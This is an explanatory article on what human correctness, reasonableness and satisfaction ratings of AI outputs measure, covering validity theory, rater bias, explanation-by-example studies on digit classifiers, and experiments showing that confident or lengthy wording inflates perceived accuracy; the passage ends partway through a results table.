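# Measuring Users' Judgements of AI Outputs: Correctness, Reasonableness and Satisfaction Ratings

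## What does a rating of an AI output measure?

Developers and researchers often evaluate an AI system by asking people to rate its outputs. Correctness and reasonableness ratings are people's judgements of how correct or reasonable an output is. A satisfaction rating is a person's report of how well an output, or a whole system, met their wishes or needs. Companies use such ratings to compare systems, and many also train language models on them through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The study of what ratings measure comes from psychology and survey research, where people have argued since at least the 1950s about when a number on a form can measure something in a person's mind.

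Suppose a gardener photographs a striped insect and asks an AI assistant what it is. The assistant says it is a wasp, and adds that wasps have two pairs of wings while hoverflies, which look similar, have one. The gardener looks again, counts one pair, and concludes that the insect is a hoverfly. A researcher then asks her to rate the answer from 1 to 7. She gives it 1 for correctness, because it named the wrong insect. She gives it 5 for reasonableness, because a sensible person could make the same mistake from a photograph. She gives it 6 for satisfaction, because it helped her identify the insect herself.

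These ratings do not contradict one another, because correctness concerns how well the answer fits the insect, reasonableness how well it fits the photograph, and satisfaction how well it fits what the gardener wanted. Her correctness rating is also her judgement of whether the answer is correct, which can be mistaken. If she had not counted the wings, she might have given the same wrong answer a 6 or a 7.

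In psychology, a construct is the attribute that a researcher wants a question to measure. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, defined it as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". By this definition, perceived correctness is an attribute of the gardener, so a researcher who treats her rating as a measurement of the answer needs separate evidence for doing so. Each question or statement she rates is an item. A scale is a set of items whose scores the researcher combines into one number, usually after using a coefficient called Cronbach's alpha to check how closely the answers to the items correlate.

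### From the question to the number

*Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (Tourangeau and Rasinski, 1988) describes four steps in answering an attitude question: interpreting the question, retrieving relevant beliefs and feelings, forming a judgement from them, and selecting a response. The paper is about opinion surveys, but rating an AI output involves the same steps.

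People can misinterpret a rating question before they have thought about the output. Tourangeau and Rasinski asked people about the Monetary Control Bill, an obscure bill before the US Congress. Support was 12.5% after neutral questions and 27.5% after a block of questions about inflation, apparently because people then took the bill for an anti-inflation measure. When the researchers repeated the experiment with another unfamiliar issue and a more clearly worded question, the effect disappeared. Key words in AI evaluation are also open to interpretation. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. These raters can score the same reply differently even if they agree about everything in it.

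Next the person has to retrieve evidence. Tourangeau and Rasinski describe retrieval as a kind of sampling that favours whatever comes to mind most easily, and they note that people who know or care little about an issue may fall back on surface cues. An AI output supplies those cues in its text. A rater who cannot tell a wasp from a hoverfly can still see that a reply is long, tidy and confident in tone. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, cite earlier work in which people judged assertive responses to be more factual than they were. Their own analysis uses PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 participants rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models. When several models answered the same prompt, the scores tracked length, layout and refusal phrases at least as closely as they tracked text features chosen to represent the attributes that a survey had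 asked participants about, including factuality. The comparison is a little unfair to the participants, because a feature computed from a response's wording is a poor measure of whether its content is true.

A person's judgement of an output depends on what they compare it with. In *Measurement*, the social psychologist Schwarz describes an example from American surveys. Fewer people support legal abortion for a married woman who wants no more children if they have just answered a question about abortion when the baby has a serious defect. The difference was 19.5 percentage points among younger respondents, but there was none among those aged 65 and over. Similarly, a mediocre answer may look good to someone who has just read a terrible one.

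A general impression can also influence ratings of separate qualities, which is called the halo effect. This could happen in PRISM because participants first gave each response an overall score, then rated the top-scoring response for factuality, fluency, safety and other attributes only after the whole conversation. A high factuality rating may reflect a participant's view of the facts, or only their memory of having liked the response. Chen and colleagues therefore treat a shared dimension of general quality as one of the rival explanations they must test.

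Finally, the person turns the judgement into one of the available answers. People take the range of a response scale as a hint about what is normal. In a German study that Schwarz reports, 37.5% of respondents said they watched television for more than two and a half hours a day when the options started at "up to 2 1/2 hours", but only 16.2% did when the options started at "up to 1/2 an hour". People may also edit an answer to make it consistent with an earlier one. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), annotators compared an AI-written answer with one from a real discussion platform and said, on a single page, which looked more human and which they would rather endorse. Their instructions sensibly told them to treat the two questions as separate judgements, but an instruction cannot guarantee separate answers.

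Some raters have no judgement to report but give a number because the form requires one. The four-step account does little to explain their ratings. In a later review, *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, Tourangeau (2018) judged that the account still generates useful research but needs supplementing with work on motivation, such as studies of respondents who settle for a good enough answer, and on the social side of being questioned. The account is best used to sort errors by their source. It is much harder to establish whether people really go through the steps in that order.

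### Construct, bias and noise

A simple model gathers all of these errors into two terms:

observed score = intended construct + systematic influences + random error

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, illustrate measurement error with a person's height. Each reading from a ruler equals the true height plus some error. If the errors scatter evenly around zero, the average of many readings approaches the true height. On dating websites, however, both men and women overstate their height, men more often and by more, so averaging thousands of profiles gives a very precise estimate that is too high.

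Reliability is how consistently a measure gives the same result across items, raters or occasions, and random error lowers it. Validity is how far evidence supports a given interpretation and use of a score. Systematic influences threaten validity even when reliability is high. In an invented example, a researcher uses correctness ratings of many answers to measure the answers' factual accuracy. The ratings have a variance of 10, with independent contributions of 2 from accuracy, 6 from fluency and 2 from random error. If the same people rated the same answers again, accuracy and fluency would affect the scores as before, so the reliability, which is the repeatable share of the variance, is 8/10 or 0.80. Many researchers would accept that reliability, but accuracy accounts for only a fifth of the variance, and the ratings correlate with accuracy at just 0.45 (the square root of 0.2).

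More raters would hardly help. If ten people with the same bias towards fluent prose rate every answer, averaging their ratings cuts the random variance from 2 to 0.2. Reliability rises to 0.98, but the correlation with accuracy rises only to 0.49. Caban (2026) makes the same point in *Measurement Without Validity* about panels that score AI agents in conversations with simulated users. If the simulation misrepresents how some groups of real users speak, the panel may agree perfectly about a distorted input.

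What counts as a systematic influence depends on the claim the ratings are meant to support. If a researcher only wants to know how correct people believe the answers are, and fluent prose makes people believe an answer, then the effect of fluency is part of the construct. Ratings that measure accuracy badly may therefore measure perceived correctness well. An influence that raises every score equally does not affect comparisons between systems, but it makes any statement about the absolute level, such as "users find the answers correct", unreliable.

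The model also assumes that random errors cancel out, but human raters' errors may not. Ghafouri and colleagues removed annotators with highly inconsistent ratings from two datasets of human feedback. This flipped the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. If those annotators had only added noise around the common average, the means would have stayed roughly the same. The shift does not establish which set of ratings was closer to the truth, since inconsistent annotators may also hold different views from the rest. The researchers also acknowledge that consistent ratings may not measure what the researcher intended. For example, a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass every test of consistency.

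Low reliability weakens the correlation between any two ratings, which statisticians can correct for under certain assumptions. Jacobs and Wallach note that a measure can also appear unreliable because the construct itself has changed between two measurements, as when people grow shorter with age. Similarly, a user whose satisfaction falls after a month with an assistant may be reporting accurately both times.

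### What makes a score valid

Researchers can check a rating by comparing it with a criterion, an independent outcome such as verified task success. This often works for factual correctness, because someone can look the answer up. But Cronbach and Meehl were concerned with attributes for which no criterion is fully adequate, and they warned that a criterion may be no better than the test. In their example, a psychiatrist rates a patient as "rigid" partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter, so a different test result would not by itself show that the test had failed.

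Their remedy was to test an interpretation against a body of evidence. They imagined a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat on hearing that they have failed an exam. If the test measures proneness to anxiety, its scores should also correlate with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness (0.45 in the example) and with an established anxiety scale (0.68). They should correlate only weakly with social class or vocational aims, since strong correlations there would suggest that the test measures academic ambition instead. Reasonableness ratings are much like this test, because nobody can look up how reasonable an answer was.

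Messick (1994), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, objected to the customary division of validity into separate types and held that an account of validity must also cover the values a score implies and the social consequences of using it. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, turned this view into a practical method: the researcher writes out the argument that leads from the score to the decision, then tests its weakest steps. The argument from the gardener's 6 might be that she was satisfied, other gardeners would be satisfied too, and satisfied users get insects identified correctly, so the company should release the assistant. The third step is false in her own case, because she was satisfied even though the assistant did not identify her insect correctly.

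In *The Concept of Validity* (2004), Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden rejected most of this. They argued that a test validly measures an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. On this account, correlations with other attributes do not establish validity, and validation research should study how the attribute affects the answer. This standard is hard to meet for an item such as "How reasonable was this output?" If raters use "reasonable" in several ways, there may be no single attribute for the scores to measure, however well they predict something useful. In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek made a different objection to the broader view, that it uses "validity" for two incompatible concerns, the meaning of a score and the justification for using it.

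Both questions need an answer for ratings of AI, so the disagreement matters less than it might seem. Borsboom's question is whether perceived correctness, or something else, produced the number. Kane's is whether the number supports the decision someone wants to base on it. Even a flawless measure of perceived correctness, which would pass Borsboom's test, could be poor grounds for calling a system accurate.

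These ideas reached AI research partly through the study of fairness. Jacobs and Wallach argued that many harms of computer systems arise when developers confuse a construct with the quantity they record. One of their examples is American healthcare programmes that used the cost of patients' past care to measure their needs. Black patients had incurred lower costs than other patients with comparable needs because they had less access to care, and in one such model only 18% of the patients selected for extra help were Black. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) extended the argument to generative AI in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*. They distinguish four levels: the loose background concept, an explicit definition of it, the instruments that apply the definition, and the resulting measurements. Much rating of AI outputs skips the explicit definition.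 If a questionnaire uses the word "reasonable" without defining it, each rater has to choose a definition.

### Who rates what, and how

Even a well-defined rating can be output-level, concerning a single output, or system-level, concerning the whole system after the person has seen many outputs. Wallach and colleagues observe that adding or averaging output-level ratings over a set of outputs is usually straightforward. A person giving a system-level rating must rely on the outputs they remember, so one memorable failure may outweigh many ordinary successes. The level of measurement can also change a finding. Chen and colleagues asked whether participants who called an attribute important also gave higher ratings to responses that had it. These participants favoured responses from models that other participants had perceived as strong on that attribute, but not individual responses that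 scored higher on the text feature designed to capture it.

It also matters whether raters are judging replies to their own prompts. PRISM participants rated replies to prompts they had written themselves. The annotators in *Too Good to Be Real?* were 100 university students who judged answers to other people's questions. Such third-party raters may judge correctness better than users, particularly if they are experts, but on satisfaction they can only report their own reaction or guess the user's. Wallach and colleagues describe a similar choice between sociolinguists, members of the groups concerned and cheaper crowdworkers for a study of demeaning language. Each would bring different knowledge to the task.

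All of these ratings are self-reports, and the alternative is to test what people can do. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) surveyed over 100 papers and found both approaches. Some studies asked people about their understanding, their satisfaction or how fair the AI seemed. Others had them predict what the AI would decide (forward simulation) or whether its decision would be correct. A person who feels that they understand a system can still fail such a test.

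Performance tests also need validation. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that an outcome measure may cover only the part of a task that AI makes easier, and that AI can raise scores through superficial fluency or verbosity. If examiners grade essays that students wrote with an assistant's help, polished prose may earn marks that the researcher then attributes to better reasoning.

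## What happened when people rated one image classifier in four ways?

Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020), in *Play MNIST For Me!*, asked people to rate a neural network on correctness, reasonableness, trust and satisfaction. The network labels images of handwritten digits with a number from 0 to 9. The ratings did not all change in the same way. People who saw examples explaining the network's answers rated its mistakes as slightly more correct. People who saw it make more mistakes trusted it less but were about as satisfied. The reasonableness ratings showed no clear result. Kenny, Ford and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example*, reported three studies of this kind, with error rates from 3% to 60%.

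Handwritten digits suit such a study because almost anyone can see whether a label is right, so the researcher can compare each correctness rating with the facts. But the error rates are artificial, because they describe the images a participant saw rather than the network's overall performance. The images come from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 digits on which many networks score above 99%. To show people an error rate of 60%, the researchers had to pick out images that the network got wrong.

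### Explaining a digit with other digits

The explanations came from a twin system, a method described in *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI* (Keane and Kenny, 2019). A neural network can be accurate but hard to understand, so the method pairs it with a simpler program that searches the same training data for similar cases. In the paper's introductory example, a network predicts the price of a house from features such as its size, location and number of rooms, and the simpler program retrieves comparable houses, much as estate agents do to justify their valuations.

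It is difficult to decide what counts as similar, because two images can match almost everywhere and differ in the one stroke that decided the label. The version used for the digits multiplies the strength of each feature that the network detects in an image by the weight that the network gives that feature for the chosen label. This product measures how much the feature contributed to the answer. The program then retrieves the training images with the most similar contributions.

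In an invented example with two features, a new image has strengths of 3 and 2, and the weights for the label "0" are 2 and 0.1, so the contributions are 6 and 0.2. Training image A has strengths of 3 and 5, and training image B has strengths of 2 and 2. B is closer to the new image in strength (a distance of 1, against 3 for A), but A is closer in contribution (0.3, against 2 for B) because it differs from the new image only in the feature with a very small weight.

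Keane and Kenny illustrate the method with a "6" that the network misclassified as "0". The program retrieved training images that were labelled "0" but looked very much like a cursive 6. Keane and Kenny concluded that, given its training, the network had "reasonably identified" the digit.

A participant who sees these examples might decide that the mistake is understandable, which should raise their reasonableness rating but not change their correctness rating. Another might begin to doubt that the image is a 6 and give a higher correctness rating. The experiments found nearly the reverse of what Keane and Kenny's comment on the image would suggest. Their comment fits the first reaction, in which examples affect reasonableness more than correctness.

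### The two experiments

The 2020 paper reports two experiments, with 165 and 184 participants. Some participants saw each image with only the network's label, while others also saw examples from the training data. The groups also differed in how many of their images the network had labelled wrongly. Participants rated individual outputs for correctness and reasonableness, and the system as a whole for correctness, reasonableness, trust and satisfaction. The trust and satisfaction scales came from *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018), which recommends ways to evaluate explanations.

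Examples raised the average correctness rating of wrong classifications from 1.62 to 1.82 out of 5. This increase was small, a twentieth of the scale's range, and people still recognised the mistakes. Ford and Keane (2022) add in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts* that examples had no such effect on ratings of correct classifications. Kenny and colleagues report in the 2021 article that examples did not improve trust either.

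The error rate had a broader effect. Participants who saw more mistakes rated the system as a whole as less correct, less reasonable and less trustworthy, but satisfaction ratings hardly changed. Differences in error rate accounted for 16% of the variation in ratings of the system's reasonableness (eta squared = .16). With at least 165 participants, an effect of that size is very unlikely to be due to chance.

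### Does the authors' diagnosis hold?

Ford, Kenny and Keane suggested that people interpreted the word "reasonable" differently, and that the satisfaction scale's items cover distinct issues. Both are plausible, but an unclear or missing effect cannot establish either. A measure may show no difference because it is faulty or because there is no difference to detect.

If people interpret "reasonable" differently, the rating could also miss a real effect while still being useful. In a hypothetical experiment, two groups of 92 people rate the same mistakes, and examples raise the average reasonableness rating by 0.20, as they did for correctness. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 0.6, the researchers have about a 62% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. If disagreement about the word increases the standard deviation to 1.0, that chance drops to about 27%. The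 researchers would then probably report no effect, even though the examples raised the average by the same amount.

The system-level result is harder to reconcile with the diagnosis, because ratings of the whole system should not have followed the error rate if "reasonable" were too ambiguous to measure anything. People may disagree about what the word means and still agree that more mistakes make a system less reasonable. The different meanings matter much more when people rate single outputs. For example, calling the "6" a "0" was a mistake that few people would make, but anyone who had seen the training data could have predicted it. Participants may also have treated system-level reasonableness as a second question about correctness, in which case the eta squared of .16 is little evidence about reasonableness itself.

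The researchers could have tested this by asking participants what they thought the word meant, or by giving some of them a definition. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, avoided the problem in a pilot study with 11 people. They asked participants which labels a reasonable classifier might give an altered digit, and the researchers decided which answers would make the network's mistake count as reasonable.

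The flat satisfaction ratings may have been accurate. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) reproduces both scales. One trust item is about whether people can count on the system "to be correct all the time", so anyone who has just watched it make mistakes has a reason to give a lower score. Most satisfaction items are about the explanation, for example whether it has enough detail. A network that makes more mistakes does not give less detailed explanations, so there is little reason for these answers to change with the error rate.

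Two of the eight satisfaction items concern accuracy and when to trust the system, and averaging all eight could hide a change in those two. This gives the "distinct issues" diagnosis some support. But if the items measured separate things, people's answers should correlate only weakly. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), five items adapted from the same scale correlated at .65 to .83. Ford and Keane's 2022 study found that average scores differed between questions, but this doesn't show that the questions measure separate things, since exam questions can vary in difficulty and still test the same ability.

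Showing people examples can raise their satisfaction ratings in some settings. Keane and Kenny describe earlier user tests by Nugent and colleagues, in which people were more satisfied with a system when it showed similar cases. The later null result therefore calls for an explanation specific to the digit studies rather than a general claim that satisfaction ratings are insensitive to examples.

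### Why did mistakes look less wrong when there were more of them?

Oddly, participants who saw more mistakes gave those mistakes higher correctness ratings on average. This might be a comparison effect like those in opinion surveys. Someone who has already seen a dozen mistakes may judge the next one less harshly than someone who sees a single mistake among 29 right answers.

The difference could also come from which images were misclassified. Participants saw 30 images in one experiment and 25 in the other, so one mistake would give an error rate of 3.3% or 4%. The lowest error rates therefore almost certainly correspond to a single wrong image, and the average correctness rating of "mistakes" in that condition is the average for that one digit. If it happened to be an obvious mistake, adding less obvious ones would raise the average. Suppose everyone would rate that image 1.2 and nine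 further mistakes 1.9 on average. The group that sees one mistake would give an average of 1.2 and the group that sees all ten would give 1.83, even though both groups would rate any given image the same.

Recruiting more participants would give a more precise average for the one digit, but that digit would still be a sample of one from all the mistakes the network could make.

A later experiment gives an idea of how much the choice of images can matter. Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023), in *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, showed 163 people 24 photographs that a network had labelled wrongly and 8 it had labelled correctly. They were testing whether examples work better with a box around the part of the image that influenced the label. They randomly divided the mislabelled photographs into two sets of 12. One group saw set A with plain examples and set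 B with boxes, and the other group saw the reverse. Participants rated their agreement with the statement "The program's labelling of the image is correct" from 1 to 5.

With boxes, the mistakes in set B received an average rating of 1.93 and those in set A 1.77. The researchers took this as evidence that boxes affect people's judgement of certain images. But both averages come from images with boxes, so the gap mostly reflects differences between the photographs. At 0.16, it is nearly as large as the 0.20 by which examples had raised correctness ratings in the digit experiments. The researchers note that if they had not swapped the sets between groups, one group's data would have shown that boxes raise correctness ratings and the other's that boxes lower them.

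Individual photographs differed far more. One showed a pot pie with lemon decorations that the network had labelled "lemon", which is wrong according to the dataset but not absurd. Seven of the 24 mistakes were ambiguous in this way, with average ratings above 2. In set B, the four ambiguous photographs averaged 3.04 with boxes, which implies an average of about 1.4 for the other eight. If a study showed people only one mistake, choosing a different photograph could therefore change the average rating by well over a point. Handwritten digits may vary less than photographs, though some 4s look like 9s.

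Researchers can avoid the problem by varying which mistakes participants in the low-error group see, or by comparing ratings only for images that appear at every error rate. Without either precaution, the finding is weak evidence that people become more lenient as mistakes accumulate.

The same arithmetic affects the claims about when trust starts to fall. Ford, Kenny and Keane report a decline as error rates rise above 4%, and the 2021 article reports one from 3% onwards. One mistake in 25 images is an error rate of 4%, and one in 30 is about 3%, so these are the lowest rates above zero that series of those lengths can produce. To find a threshold in people's tolerance, a researcher would need to show some participants no mistakes and others one mistake in a much longer series.

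The choice of images is less likely to explain the other results. Participants who saw more mistakes had a good reason to trust the system less, whichever mistakes they saw. The choice of images also doesn't explain the rise from 1.62 to 1.82, as long as the groups with and without examples saw the same images.

### When people cannot read the digits

In all of these experiments, participants could usually see that a label was wrong. In 2022, Ford and Keane removed this advantage by asking 96 English speakers to rate labels for numerals in Kannada, a script from the Indian state of Karnataka, as well as for MNIST digits. Each participant rated both collections and saw three examples with every image. Each collection had 12 correct labels and 9 wrong ones, and the researchers matched the images by a measure of visual similarity. Before rating each collection, participants saw an average image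 of every numeral with its name.

The first two rows of the table give Ford and Keane's average correctness ratings. The last row follows from them.

| Labels rated | Familiar digits | Kannada digits |
|---|---|---|
| 12 correct labels | 4.80 | 4.26 |
| 9 wrong labels | 2.15 | 3.15 |
| All 21 labels | 3.66 | 3.78 |

Participants were much worse at telling correct labels from wrong ones in Kannada. They rated correct labels lower and wrong labels higher, but the two shifts almost cancelled out, so their average rating of all the labels barely changed. Someone who looked only at that average would conclude that people judged the two collections similarly.

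Ford and Keane also counted a rating of 4 or 5 as accepting a label and a rating of 1 or 2 as rejecting it. By this count, participants rejected 77% of the wrong labels for familiar digits but only 43% of those for Kannada digits. The percentages appear to leave out undecided ratings of 3. For the correct labels, 96 people rating 12 images should have given 1,152 ratings per collection, but the reported totals are 1,144 and 1,097. If Ford and Keane also left out ratings of 3 for the wrong labels, participants accepted wrong Kannada labels more often than they rejected them.

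Trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the two collections. Ford and Keane were surprised that familiarity made no difference to trust, but the last row of the table suggests a reason. Participants who missed half the mistakes did not know they had missed them, so if people judge a system by how correct its answers seem overall, the two collections should have left them with similar impressions.

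The study cannot establish whether the examples helped, because every participant saw them. Ford and Keane nevertheless conclude that the examples did not improve people's ability to spot mistakes in Kannada. Comparisons with the earlier experiments are also risky. Mistakes on familiar digits averaged 2.15 here, compared with 1.82 when participants saw examples in 2020. The difference might be because 43% of the labels were wrong, or because the images were different.

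The choice of examples also affects how wrong a mistake looks. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, Ford and Keane (2025) showed Kannada digits to 98 people who were not experts in the script. Half of the network's 36 labels were wrong. One group saw the nearest training images, chosen as before, and the other saw training images typical of the label the network had given. When the network mislabelled a digit, the nearest images were likely to be unusual examples that resembled it, which made the label look plausible. Typical examples made the mismatch easier to see.

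People who saw typical examples gave wrong labels an average correctness rating of 2.49, compared with 2.83 in the other group. The two groups rated correct labels almost identically, at 4.33 and 4.35. Those who saw typical examples judged 70% of the labels accurately and took 12.9 seconds per image, while the other group judged 65% accurately and took 15.7 seconds. Both groups saw examples, so the experiment does not show that typical examples are better than none.

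Trust and satisfaction ratings again showed no significant difference (p = .153 and p = .993). Each participant saw only one kind of example, so they couldn't judge whether another kind would have helped them more or less. Satisfaction ratings collected this way are a poor basis for choosing between two explanations, even if they accurately measure how satisfied each person felt.

Explanations did lower ratings of mistakes in an experiment with text. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 90 people to judge a chatbot's claims about website visits, after deliberately putting errors in some of the claims. Participants who could see the steps and results behind each claim rated the wrong claims as less accurate than those who saw program code or no explanation.

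## How well do correctness ratings track actual correctness?

People who rated labels for numerals in a script they could not read missed many of the mistakes, but their average rating barely changed. Such a failure can go unnoticed in an average because the average mixes three properties of the ratings. Discrimination is the extent to which people rate right outputs above wrong ones. Calibration is how closely people's stated confidence matches the share of outputs that are right. Bias is a general tendency to rate outputs as "correct" or "incorrect", whatever the output.

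### Discrimination, calibration and bias

To measure any of these properties, a researcher has to know which outputs are right. If people either accept or reject each output, the researcher can then calculate the hit rate, which is the share of right outputs that people accept, and the false-acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that they accept. If both rates are 80%, a person's acceptance of an output is no evidence that it is right.

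For ratings on a scale, researchers often use the AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen right output has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, usually with ties counting as half. Suppose someone rates three right answers 6, 5 and 3, and two wrong answers 5 and 2. Of the six possible pairs, the right answer has the higher rating in four and ties in one, so the AUC is 4.5/6, or 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and rating every right answer above every wrong one gives 1. Adding a point to every rating would leave the AUC unchanged, so the AUC cannot show whether someone's ratings are too high or too low overall.

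To measure calibration, researchers need ratings they can compare with a frequency. Someone who rates each of ten answers 70% likely to be right expects about seven to be right, but a rating of 5 out of 7 doesn't correspond to a specific share of right answers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) used a standard measure, expected calibration error. They sorted answers into bands by stated confidence, compared the average confidence in each band with the share of answers that were right, and averaged the differences, giving more weight to bands with more answers.

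Good calibration does not imply good discrimination, or vice versa. A person who says "75%" about every answer from a system that is right three quarters of the time has a calibration error of zero, but their ratings do not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Someone who says "60%" about every right answer and "40%" about every wrong one separates them perfectly, with an AUC of 1, but has a calibration error of 40 percentage points.

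A bias towards one answer can make poor judgement look accurate. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), people and AI models judged whether portraits were real photographs or AI-made. Claude Opus 4.8 correctly labelled 96.2% of the AI-made portraits, but it also labelled 68.2% of the real photographs as AI-made. The people correctly labelled 84.7% of the AI-made portraits and 85.7% of the photographs, so they had almost no bias towards either answer. A test that used only AI-made portraits would have ranked the model above the people.

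### A worse system with better ratings

In an invented example, two systems each answer 100 questions, and people accept or reject each answer. System B makes more mistakes than System A, but its answers sound more confident.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 80 | 70 |
| Hit rate | 90% | 95% |
| False-acceptance rate | 60% | 80% |
| Right answers accepted | 72 | 66.5 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 12 | 24 |
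| Apparent accuracy | 84% | 90.5% |

People accepted 12 of System A's 20 mistakes and rejected 8 of its right answers. These errors nearly cancelled out, so System A's apparent accuracy is only four points too high, which could mislead a researcher into thinking that people judged it well. People accepted 24 of System B's mistakes and rejected only 3.5 of its right answers, so System B appears 6.5 points more accurate than System A but is actually 10 points less accurate.

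The table follows from a simple formula, in which p is the system's true accuracy, H the hit rate and F the false-acceptance rate:

apparent accuracy = p × H + (1 − p) × F

If H and F stay the same, apparent accuracy changes by only H − F times the change in true accuracy. For System A, H − F is 0.30, so making it 10 points more accurate would raise its apparent accuracy by just 3 points, which a slightly more hesitant tone could easily offset.

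System B's advantage seems to come mostly from people's bias towards rating its answers "correct". Signal-detection theory separates this bias from the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Under the theory's usual assumptions, this ability is somewhat lower for System B (a sensitivity of 0.80, against 1.03 for System A), but people lean much further towards "correct" (a criterion of −1.24, against −0.77, where zero means no leaning).

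A researcher who knows H and F can calculate the true accuracy as (apparent accuracy − F) / (H − F). This gives 0.24/0.30, or 80%, for System A and 0.105/0.15, or 70%, for System B. H and F have to come from the system being assessed, since using System A's rates for System B would give an accuracy of about 102%.

### Confident wording and length

A similar reversal appeared in an early experiment with language models. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They added instructions telling the models to sound either cautious and unfamiliar with the topic or authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers, who could not see these instructions, marked whether each response contained factual errors and other faults. To estimate the true error rates, the three researchers checked 300 of the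 responses themselves and called their own annotations "expert".

Crowdworkers reported factual errors in 7.1% of the cautious responses, 4.3% of those written without special instructions and 2.2% of the assertive ones. The experts' figures rose in the same order, from 12.5% to 20.3% to 24.6%. Anyone relying on the crowdworkers would have concluded that the assertive responses were the most accurate. These figures exclude refusals, which the cautious instruction made much more common.

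The evidence for the reversal is weaker than the evidence for the gap between the two groups of raters. The experts' percentages are consistent with 6 errors in 48 cautious responses and 14 in 57 assertive ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Cautious responses also tended to be shorter, so they had fewer claims to get wrong. The experts knew what the experiment was testing, and they acknowledge that their ratings were not strictly unbiased. Still, they reported more factual errors than the crowdworkers for every tone, and the gap was widest for assertive responses.

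The crowdworkers were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they probably had little time to do so. They earned 60 pence per pair of responses, and median pay across the experiments was just over £13 an hour. At that rate, they spent under three minutes on each pair, and in that time they had to check both responses for seven kinds of fault.

Agreement among the crowdworkers would not have revealed the problem, because they shared the bias. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, their agreement about factual errors was 0.64 on a coefficient where 1 is perfect, which Hosking and colleagues considered good. That experiment also produced evidence of a halo effect. When the researchers included a response written for a different prompt, crowdworkers marked it as less factual as well as less relevant, even though answering the wrong question does not make a statement false.

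Hosking and colleagues used models that are now very old, and they did not calculate how well crowdworkers could tell correct responses from incorrect ones. Steyvers and colleagues calculated this in experiments with 301 people. Participants read a question and a model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. With the models' ordinary explanations, participants' estimates had an AUC between 0.59 and 0.60. The probabilities that the models themselves assigned to their answers had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, so these probabilities contained information about the models' errors that the explanations did not convey.

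In a second experiment, with 179 of the participants, the researchers varied how sure the explanations sounded and how long they were. People were most confident in an answer when it began with "I am sure", less confident after "I am somewhat sure", and least confident after "I am not sure". Longer explanations, much like System B's tone, biased people towards judging answers correct. They raised confidence but did not help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones, with an AUC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers that came with only a statement of certainty.

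Wording can help if it reflects the model's own probabilities. In a simulation using trials they had already run, Steyvers and colleagues kept only those where the wording did this, and both discrimination and calibration improved. People's own answers to the multiple-choice questions became no more accurate. The calibration results also depend on the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many that were hard for the models, which were right only 50% to 63% of the time. The same confidence in the models' answers would have been less excessive if the models had been right more often.

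### What helps people notice a wrong answer?

More recent experiments have tested what information a system could show people to help them judge its outputs. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers. Each question came with a response from a fictional AI, which was wrong half the time. Some responses included an explanation, links to sources or both.

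In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recruited 125 high-school graduates to judge answers to problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw four right answers and four wrong ones, and earned 25 cents for every accurate judgement. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other groups also saw either the model's full reasoning trace (the text it generated before answering), a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it.

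In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) studied a task in which a person who can see a target pattern describes the pieces needed to make it, and an AI chooses from 24 similar-looking pieces. They showed 210 people recordings of these exchanges and asked each participant how likely it was that the AI had picked the intended piece, how confident it sounded and what they would do next. Most participants could not see the board.

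The table gives the percentage of right and wrong outputs that people accepted. In Kim and colleagues' study, accepting an answer meant submitting it as one's own.

| What people saw | Right accepted | Wrong accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kim and colleagues** | | | |
| Answer only | 67.2 | 78.2 | −11.0 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 | −4.6 |
| Answer and sources | 73.4 | 68.2 | 5.2 |
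| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9 | 76.9 | 3.0 |
| **Palod and colleagues** | | | |
| Answer only | 60.4 | 54.2 | 6.2 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0 | 54.0 | 21.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0 | 51.0 | 15.0 |
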